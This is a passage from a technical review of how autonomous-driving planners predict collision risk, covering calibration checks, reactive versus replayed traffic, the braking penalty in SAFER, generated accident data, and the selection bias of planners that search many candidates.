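These scores allow a rough estimate of how often each method picked the better path. The two planners' scores add up to 94.9, and the better path averages 94.2, so the worse path averages 0.7. A method that picks correctly with probability q then scores about 94.2q + 0.7(1 − q). That puts *ReSim* at about 78% correct, *ReSim* without simulated data at 74%, and Vista's reward at 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Averaging the two paths did better than choosing between them with Vista's reward. Both paths belong to the same scene, so the test compares actions within a scene, as a planner must.

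Yang and colleagues had no real footage to compare with their generated videos of hazardous driving. For ordinary driving, they could measure how closely the motion in a video followed the requested path, but for hazardous driving they asked people which model's video looked more realistic and followed the path better. People preferred *ReSim*, but a video can look right even when the distance to the next car is off by a metre.

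### Checking predicted risks on constant-speed paths

*CoSel* comes closest to an acceleration sweep that predicts actual collision probabilities, but it varies speed instead. The researchers laid out 15 paths at different constant speeds in each of 5,962 frames from two simulated towns not used in training. For each of the 89,430 paths, they compared the predicted risk over 4 s with whether the path would have touched another road user moving as recorded.

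The ranking was good, with an AUROC of 0.928. Assuming that other road users keep their present velocity gave 0.825, and using the true future motion of everyone detected gave 0.946. A planner that rejects paths above a fixed risk also needs the level to be right, which the calibration check tests:

| Predicted risk | Observed collision frequency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 |
| 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 0.65 | 0.46 |
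| 0.75 | 0.57 |

*CoSel* rejects a path when its predicted risk exceeds 0.3, which by this check corresponds to a true risk of about 0.2, so the planner is somewhat more cautious than its setting suggests. But it underestimates risk at the bottom of the scale, where about one in 34 probes with a predicted risk of zero hit somebody. This error matters a great deal in use because the planner's chosen path had a predicted risk of exactly zero at 63% of the decision steps in the closed-loop trials. Better motion forecasts would remove only part of the error. Even with the true future motion of every detected road user, 1.8% of the zero-risk probes ended in contact, presumably with road users that the sensors had missed.

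Probes make calibration more informative for planning because they include speeds that the recorded driver did not choose. But pooling all the speeds can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose half the probes with a predicted risk of 0.35 are slow and half are fast, and 4% of the slow ones and 44% of the fast ones collide. The observed collision frequency is 0.24, so the predictor appears to overestimate risk, although it underestimates the risk of driving fast. A separate calibration table for each speed, or for each acceleration in a sweep, would reveal this error.

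### When other road users react

In *CoSel*'s check, road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the probe's speed. *CoSel*'s predictor also forecasts their motion without knowing which path the ego vehicle will take. Both the prediction and the reference therefore ignore how road users would react to the ego vehicle, so comparing the two cannot show how much those reactions matter. NAVSIM also scores paths against traffic that doesn't react, so the "better" path in the *ReSim* experiment is better only under that assumption.

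A merge shows how far the right answer can move. Suppose the ego vehicle has just joined a lane at 15 m/s, 12 m in front of a car doing 20 m/s. If the car behind is a replay that keeps its speed, and the ego vehicle accelerates at a, the gap after t seconds is

12 − 5t + ½at².

Over a 4 s horizon, the ego vehicle avoids contact only if it accelerates at more than 1 m/s². If it holds its speed, it collides after 2.4 s.

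Now let the driver behind react after 1 s and brake at 3 m/s². At that moment the gap is 7 + a/2 and the closing speed is 5 − a, so the smallest gap is

7 + a/2 − (5 − a)² / (2(3 + a)).

This gap stays above zero for any a above −17/27, or about −0.63 m/s². Holding speed now leaves a gap of 2.8 m. For every acceleration between −0.63 and 1 m/s², the cars collide in the replay but not when the driver reacts. A predictor that had correctly learned how drivers respond would therefore look badly wrong when compared with the replay.

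Replay can also hide danger. Suppose that in the recording the ego vehicle drove into a junction without hesitating while another driver waited. If the tester makes the ego vehicle hesitate, the replayed driver still waits, so the hesitation looks harmless. A real driver might take the hesitation as a signal to go, and the two vehicles could collide.

*CoSel*'s collisions show how a safety score can mislead when other road users don't react to the car. In 72 staged emergencies, *CoSel* collided with a pedestrian 13 times. Nine of the pedestrians walked into the side of the moving car, and the other four collided with the front of the car when it had almost stopped. Many real pedestrians would have stopped walking. *CoSel* was also tested on a benchmark in which a pedestrian runs along the lane behind the car at 3 m/s and catches any car that slows down, so the benchmark treats braking as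 the mistake.

Khanzada and colleagues ran live traffic in the simulator, which lets other vehicles respond, but the result then depends on how well the simulated drivers resemble real ones. When *CoSel*'s planner evaluates stopping, it applies a written rule that vehicles behind will brake for it, but only after 0.5 s and at no more than 4 m/s². A sweep would sensibly report both reference curves, because in the merge, the accelerations between the two thresholds are safe only if another vehicle brakes, and an engineer may not want a planner to depend on that.

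### Changing the hazard and watching the plan

The converse test keeps the ego vehicle's situation the same, adds or removes a hazard, and checks whether the planned motion changes. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Alpamayo 1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Their paired CARLA scenes differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. With the obstacle present, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it.

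A simple classifier could use the model's internal visual features to tell blocked scenes from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But the planned distance depended mainly on how fast the car had been going. In 273 real scenes, it had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the obstacle. When the researchers used the obstacle's exact position to steer path generation towards stopping, the share of paths that hit it fell to 14.5%, and in all the remaining cases the obstacle was only 8 m away. The model could therefore plan a stop, but visual information had too little influence on its plan.

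Reactions were similarly weak in the 4,273 real scenes that Theodoridis and colleagues edited. Even in the most favourable combination of model, object and distance, 62% of the plans were unsafe. AutoVLA moved its planned path by less than 5 cm on average in 35% of the scenes with a crossing pedestrian. The two models with several published training stages scored higher on ordinary driving after later stages but reacted less to the hazards. ReCogDrive's score on ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while the share of low-speed scenes in which showing it an inserted car changed its plan from unsafe to safe fell from about 10% to 3%.

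Theodoridis and colleagues judged a single 4 s plan per scene, so they would have missed a model that braked a moment later. Cercola and colleagues checked for such late braking by letting Alpamayo 1.5 replan repeatedly as it approached a car stopped ahead. In the 24 scenes where it had to brake, it slowed by about 2 m/s and still hit the car in 13.

A system with a good risk predictor can still fail this test, because the predictor only informs the planner's decisions. Before settling on its final design, *CoSel* trained a network to predict whether each candidate path would lead to contact within 2 s. The network reached an AUROC of 0.945 on new frames. When it was used to choose among the planner's final candidates in 19 situations that had ended with the car hitting a pedestrian, it prevented one collision. In the other 18, the planner had discarded every safe speed before the network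 scored the candidates.

Conversely, a car that brakes whenever a state-only risk score passes a threshold will respond properly to an inserted pedestrian, even though the score does not change when the proposed acceleration is varied. A planner can also pass the hazard test without detecting the hazard. When Cercola and colleagues gave another model, VaVAM, the same frame repeatedly instead of a moving video, none of its paths hit an obstacle because they were all too short to reach one.

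## Can training make predicted risk respond correctly, and is the driving then safer?

Recorded driving contains few bad actions, and the usual training loss never compares two actions in the same scene. Qu and colleagues address both problems in their planning system, SAFER. They add staged failures to the data and a penalty to the loss for rating harder braking as riskier. The resulting risk head responds to the planned action in the scenes they examined, and using it made simulated driving safer. But no experiment shows how much the braking penalty contributed.

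### Staging failures in a simulator

SAFER learned from about 610 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator. The driving times and collision rates below follow from the published totals.

| Driver | Driving time | Collisions | Average time between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agent | 278 h | 1,669 | 10 min |
| Thirteen less-trained agents, with random noise | 279 h | 28,629 | 35 s |
| Expert with random noise and scripted mistakes | 56 h | 268 | 12 min |

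In one scripted mistake, the late brake, the expert starts to brake for a hazard, but the script holds the previous throttle for another 0.5 to 1 s. The script does this only if the expert could still stop in time afterwards. In the other mistake, the script keeps the vehicle stopped for 3 to 8 s after it should have moved off. The expert drives on for a few seconds after either mistake, so the data also contain the recovery.

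The less-trained agents accounted for 94% of the collisions. The scripted mistakes rarely led to collisions, as they were designed to, so the model mainly learns from them which delays are survivable. Crashes by the less-trained agents can mislead a predictor, because an agent that brakes late may also steer badly. The random noise gives clearer evidence of an action's effect, because it changes the command for reasons unrelated to the scene.

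### The braking penalty, step by step

The risk head predicts whether a collision has happened by each step, so a recorded collision at 0.9 s gives labels of 0 for the first eight of the 16 steps and 1 for the other eight. Recordings stop at the collision, so Qu and colleagues fill in the missing steps with 1. They also start a training example at every step before a crash, because otherwise these crashes would appear in training only at the far end of the head's horizon.

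These labels cover only the actions that the drivers took. The braking penalty adds a comparison with an action they did not take:

1. Take the 16 recorded acceleration commands, which run from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle).
2. Draw one offset β between 0.1 and 0.5 and subtract it from all 16 commands. Raise any result below −1 to −1, and leave the steering alone.
3. Roll out both sequences with the world model, starting from the same history.
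4. Compare the two predicted risks at each step, and penalise the head wherever the braked copy has the higher one.

In symbols, the penalty for collisions is

(1/16) Σ_k max(0, R̂_k(a − β) − R̂_k(a)).

Suppose the head predicts risks of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 at three steps for the recorded actions, and 0.16, 0.24 and 0.20 for the braked copy. The braked copy has the higher risk only at the first step, where the difference is 0.06, so the penalty averaged over the three steps is 0.06/3 = 0.02.

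Qu and colleagues block the penalty's gradient at the risk head's inputs, so the penalty changes the head's weights but not the world model's. If the gradient reached the world model, the easiest way to remove the penalty would be to make the predicted future of the recorded actions look more dangerous. The world model would then learn to satisfy the penalty instead of learning what happens on the road.

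Blocking the gradient prevents the penalty from correcting the world model's mistakes. If the world model wrongly predicts that braking leads to a dangerous position, the penalty can only train the head to give that position a lower risk, even though the position may be dangerous when another action leads to it.

### A constant predictor passes

A predictor that returns 0.35 for every action has a penalty of exactly zero, and so does any head that uses only the present state. The penalty can discourage a reversed response, but it cannot make an insensitive predictor respond to actions. That sensitivity has to come from the collision labels and the variety of actions in the data.

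Requiring predicted risk to fall by some minimum amount when the car brakes would rule out a predictor that always outputs the same risk. But it would also penalise correct predictions on an empty road, where braking doesn't change the risk.

The penalty may also be wrong where braking adds risk, such as when a car is close behind. The head can reduce the penalty by predicting higher risk for the recorded actions or lower risk for the braked copy. A collision label constrains the prediction for the recorded actions, but the copy has no label because nobody drove it. If the copy would have caused a rear-end collision, only other recordings of such collisions can raise its predicted risk again.

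The penalty is also weak at low risk because it compares probabilities. If braking moves the raw score from −7 to −5, the odds of a collision rise about sevenfold, but the probability rises only from 0.001 to 0.007, so the penalty is 0.006. This does little harm to a planner that subtracts 50 times the risk, but it could leave many curves reversed at low risk. If the recorded driver was already braking fully, the braked copy is identical to the original and the penalty has no effect.

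Qu and colleagues don't report results for a version of the system trained without the penalty. In their closest comparison, they switch off the planner's whole risk term. They also don't report how often the trained head still rates a braked copy as riskier.

The missing experiment would train two heads on the same data, one with the penalty and one without, and run acceleration sweeps on scenes from towns not in that data. The share of wrong-sign steps would be a poor main result, because the penalty trains the head on almost exactly that measure, and a head that predicts the same risk at every acceleration scores perfectly. Within-scene AUROC against simulated outcomes would be more informative. Scenes with a following car or crossing traffic would also be informative, because a head that had only learned "braking is safe" would fail on them.

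### Does the trained head respond to the action?

In the check on 450 recorded collisions, SAFER's risk head also gave no false alarms at a threshold of 0.5. Its highest collision probability over 4,500 uneventful moments was 0.29, and from 1 s before impact it gave at least 95% of the collisions a probability above 0.5. But the check compares different scenes, so it doesn't show whether predicted risk responds correctly to different actions in the same scene.

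A smaller analysis in the same paper is closer to a sensitivity test. For 200 recorded collisions, Qu and colleagues compared the predicted risk of three action sequences in the same scene:

| Action sequence | Mean predicted risk |
|---|---|
| The recorded driver's, which led to the collision | 0.166 |
| Proposed by a network that imitates the expert | 0.016 |
| Chosen by the planner | 0.013 |

The planner's low figure is unsurprising, since the planner searches for actions with low predicted risk. The imitation network's figure is better evidence because that network never uses the risk head. Its proposals received a tenth of the predicted risk of the recorded actions, so the head must have been responding to the action. Nobody ran the alternatives in the simulator, so their true risk is unknown.

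Individual planning decisions show the same response to acceleration. In one scene, the ego vehicle is moving at 5.9 m/s and a car has stopped 16 m ahead. Candidate plans that keep accelerating, to a predicted 8.3 m/s, have a collision probability above 0.5 by 1.5 to 1.6 s. The chosen plan holds its speed for 1.2 s, then brakes, and has a collision probability below 0.001.

A hand calculation gives a rough check of the timing. A car accelerating steadily from 5.9 to 8.3 m/s covers 11.4 m in 1.6 s. If the 16 m is measured between the centres of two cars about 4.6 m long, the gap between their bumpers is also 11.4 m and the prediction is right. If the 16 m is already the gap between bumpers, the head predicts the collision too early.

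### Closed-loop results

Qu and colleagues' comparison with and without the risk term is part of a longer series of tests on the same 76 CARLA routes. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

| Version | Driving score | Routes completed without a collision | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
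|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network alone | 0.647 | 38.6% | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| Planner without the risk term | 0.620 | 38.2% | 31.7 | 20.6 |
| Planner with the risk term | 0.702 | 50.4% | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| The same, world model adapted online | 0.719 | 48.7% | 22.7 | 14.7 |
| The same, reward and risk heads also adapted | 0.768 | 57.5% | 20.6 | 8.8 |
| Retrained with more pedestrian data, then adapted | 0.801 | 61.8% | 16.0 | 5.5 |

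Planning without the risk term was no safer than imitation. Adding the term raised the driving score by 0.082, with a 95% interval of 0.034 to 0.131. This is good evidence that the head's predictions helped the planner, regardless of how the braking penalty affected those predictions.

In the online versions, the planner drove for another 28 hours and the system learned from that driving. Adapting only the world model did not reduce pedestrian collisions. They fell when the reward and risk heads were adapted too, but because both heads changed at once, the improvement can't be credited to the risk head alone. Online adaptation did not change the driving score in the two towns that supplied no training data.

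The last version was trained for another 6.5 million steps, including scenes where pedestrians stepped into the vehicle's path. Collisions fell again, but the share of runs where the vehicle got stuck rose from 6.6% to 11.0%, so some of the extra safety probably came from driving more timidly.

A system can evidently learn to avoid collisions from staged failures without an explicit risk score. DreamerV3, an established method that trains a driving policy inside a learned world model, has no separate collision-risk head, but it learned from the same corpus as SAFER, including the failures. Its driving score was 0.82, statistically indistinguishable from SAFER's 0.80, and it hit 1.1 pedestrians per 100 km, compared with SAFER's 5.5.

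The result was different in another simulator, MetaDrive, in scenarios with an adversarial vehicle designed to cause crashes. DreamerV3 crashed in 44.3% of them and SAFER in 31.4%. But SAFER, unlike DreamerV3, was also trained online in MetaDrive, so the risk head may not explain the gap.

### Trying dangerous actions deliberately

SAFER gets most of its failures from weak drivers. In *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the learning system chooses which failures to try. At each decision in the simulator, the model scores 50 candidate action sequences by predicted progress and violations. Early in training, the vehicle executes random candidates. By the end, it executes one of the five worst-scoring candidates 30% of the time and one of the five best-scoring candidates otherwise.

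Executing a candidate that looks bad corrects the model by providing an example of a crash or by showing that the prediction was too pessimistic. If a candidate that looks good ends in a crash, the result corrects a prediction that was too optimistic, which is the more dangerous error for a planner.

| Candidates executed in training | Driving score (out of 100) | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
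| Random, good-looking and bad-looking | 88.31 | 70.48% |
| Random and good-looking | 83.86 | 61.74% |
| Random only | 70.41 | 46.82% |

These scores can't be compared with SAFER's because they come from a different CARLA benchmark. Sun and colleagues report one score per variant, with no spread between training runs. Still, the 4.5-point gain from adding the bad-looking candidates is the most direct evidence that practising dangerous actions improves later driving.

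The finished model predicted 99% of pedestrian collisions, but only 52% of its pedestrian alarms were correct. For vehicle collisions, the figures were 84% and 62%. These figures pool many scenes, so they don't show whether the model correctly ranks the risks of braking and accelerating within a single scene.

### Adding generated accidents

*RISE* adds crashes to real recordings without using a driving simulator. For its dataset, CounterDrive, a video generator turns a frame of a recorded drive into a 10 s clip of, for example, an accident. Human annotators remove badly distorted clips and mark when each incident begins. The training set has 7,445 clips.

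For each verified pair, the loss compares the predicted risk of the real clip with that of the generated accident, from the start of the incident onwards:

max(0, 1 + r_real − r_accident).

Unlike the braking penalty, this loss includes a margin. A constant predictor has a loss of 1 on every pair, so the model has to learn some difference between the clips. On held-out clips, the AUROC rose from about 0.5 to between 0.93 and 0.96.

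The difference the network learned may not be the effect of the ego vehicle's action. Some of the accidents begin with another road user, and a generated clip can change the surrounding traffic as well as the ego vehicle's motion. The riskier clip in each training pair is also always generated, so the network could reduce its loss by recognising generated video. Testing a range of ego-vehicle accelerations in one fixed scene would distinguish these explanations.

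CounterDrive improved planning only slightly. Adding it to the basic system raised the driving score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 89.7 to 90.5. When the system already had its other new component, which decides how far ahead to predict, the gain was 0.3 points. Most driving in NAVSIM ends without an accident, so a better accident predictor may not be able to raise the score much.

### Keeping the prediction near a physical formula

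Luo and colleagues limit how far training can move their FutureRisk score from physics. They start with the time a driver needs to respond safely,

reaction time + closing speed / available deceleration + a small allowance.

A network can multiply this time by a factor from ½ to 2. With a reaction time of 1 s, a closing speed of 8 m/s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the formula gives 2 s before the allowance, so the network can set it anywhere from 1 to 4 s. A second network estimates when a critical event will occur, and the score combines the two. A final learned correction can then raise or lower the raw score by up to 2 before it is converted to a probability.

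The last bound still lets a risk of 0.10 become anything from 0.015 to 0.45. Corrections within it can also reverse the order of two candidates. Risks of 0.2 and 0.5 are only 1.4 apart in raw score, and two opposite corrections can close a gap of up to 4. The order is guaranteed only for pairs as far apart in raw score as 0.11 and 0.89. In a scene with one other vehicle, a correction that depended on the scene but not on the candidate would never change the order.

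On simulated accidents, the physical time without learned adjustments gave an AUROC of 0.731, and the full score gave 0.793. A planner can't use the FutureRisk score yet, because computing it requires the other vehicles' actual motion. Luo and colleagues leave online risk estimation to future work.

### Scoring the next state in an older robot study

Scoring a predicted state instead of an action predates these driving systems. Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, compared the two approaches on a simulated robot arm. To make the training data, they put the arm in a random state, executed a random action for 0.1 s, then let a policy trained to evade obstacles take over for 2 s. They labelled each trial by whether the arm hit anything. Random actions don't depend on how dangerous the situation is,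 so these data avoid the confounding found in recorded driving.

One network received the current state and the action, and another received the next state. When either predicted too much risk, the evasive policy replaced the action. In tests with random actions, the network that received the next state gave the longest time between collisions at any given rate of replacement.

The advantage was less consistent once the arm had learned a reaching task. When obstacles moved on fixed orbits, the average time to a collision rose from 423 to 887 s in one setting and from 428 to 1,647 s in another. The results barely differed when balls were thrown at the arm, and near a moving human the better method depended on the setting. Kiemel and colleagues also assumed that the obstacles' next positions could be forecast. A driving model has to make those forecasts itself, so its errors would reduce the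 benefit.

### Why the chosen action is often the misjudged one

Even a well-trained predictor makes errors, and a planner tends to choose actions that those errors make look better than they are. Qu and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1. As before, J is the model's score, J* is the true score and e is the error. The candidate with the best true score is a*, and the planner's choice is â. The errors average zero for every fixed candidate.

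The planner picks the highest score, so J(â) ≥ J(a*). On average J(a*) equals J*(a*), because a* is a fixed candidate. The average of J(â) is therefore at least J*(a*), and subtracting the average of J*(â) from both sides gives

E[e(â)] ≥ E[J*(a*) − J*(â)] ≥ 0.

The planner thus overestimates how good its choice is by at least as much as that choice falls short of the best action. Their Proposition 2 bounds this shortfall using only the prediction errors on the chosen action â and the best action a*, so a predictor can be accurate for nearly every candidate and still cause a crash if it is wrong about the one the planner chooses.

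The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. In the earlier example, the best-looking of ten equally good candidates appeared 7.7 points better than it was. With 270 candidates, the number SAFER scores at each decision, it would appear about 14 points better. Real candidates resemble one another and share errors, so the true increase is smaller.

An acceleration sweep can easily miss the candidates on which the predictor fails. Suppose 1% of candidates lead to a collision that the predictor misses, and these errors are independent. A sweep of six accelerations has a 6% chance of including at least one of them, while a search over 270 candidates has a 93% chance. The sweep also covers only constant accelerations. A SAFER candidate has 16 separate acceleration commands and 16 steering commands, so the search includes sequences such as accelerating for a second and then braking.

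The selection effect in the system's own collisions can be large. In the last 1.6 s before impact, the head gave the executed plan a collision probability above 0.5 in only 4% of vehicle collisions and 5% of pedestrian collisions. If the head flags 96 of every 100 candidate plans that lead to a collision, and the planner rejects all 96, every remaining collision comes from the four plans the head missed, even though its detection rate across all such candidates is still 96%.

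Unfamiliar scenes may also have contributed, since the recorded collisions came from the training data and the system's own collisions did not. A tester could separate the two causes by running the head on other drivers' collisions along the same routes.

To find the errors that the planner will exploit, testers should add the planner's highest-scoring candidates to the sweep and run them in the simulator. Training on the planner's own driving, as in SAFER's online stage, also exposes these errors, because taking an action that was wrongly rated safe leads to a recorded crash.

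### A separate check on the chosen action

A system can also check the chosen action without using the learned risk score. Before the robot arm executes an action, Kiemel and colleagues simulate that action followed by up to 3 s of the evasive policy. If the simulation contains a collision, the arm takes the evasive action instead. Each approved action therefore has an escape that was collision-free in simulation.

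With random actions and no check, the arm hit something after about 3 s on average. The table gives the average time to a collision when a check looks 2 s ahead, and when an earlier method brakes to a stop instead of evading.

| Obstacles | Check with evasive policy | Check with braking only |
|---|---|---|
| Objects on fixed orbits | over 2,000 s | 13.9 s |
| Balls thrown from random directions | 160 s | 21.3 s |
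| Human arm moving to random targets | 72 s | 31.9 s |

The check is excellent when the simulation matches reality and much weaker when the obstacles move unpredictably. Braking alone does badly because an obstacle can still hit an arm that has stopped. The 2 s simulation also took two to five times as long as the motion it simulated, which is too slow for real-time use on the desktop processor tested.

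A simple check for following another car needs hardly any computation. Suppose both cars can brake at 8 m/s². If the gap is g, the ego vehicle's speed is v and the leader's speed is u, the ego vehicle can still avoid the leader after a sudden stop when

g + u²/16 ≥ v²/16.

In the earlier scene, the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s, 25 m behind a leader travelling at 12 m/s. If a flat risk predictor lets the planner accelerate at 2 m/s² and the leader keeps its speed, the condition fails after 0.65 s and the check brakes. Without the check, the vehicles would collide after 2.4 s.

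This formula ignores the car behind and any brake delay, and it relies on the same measured gap as the planner. If the cameras miss the car ahead, both the predictor and the check will allow the vehicle to accelerate.
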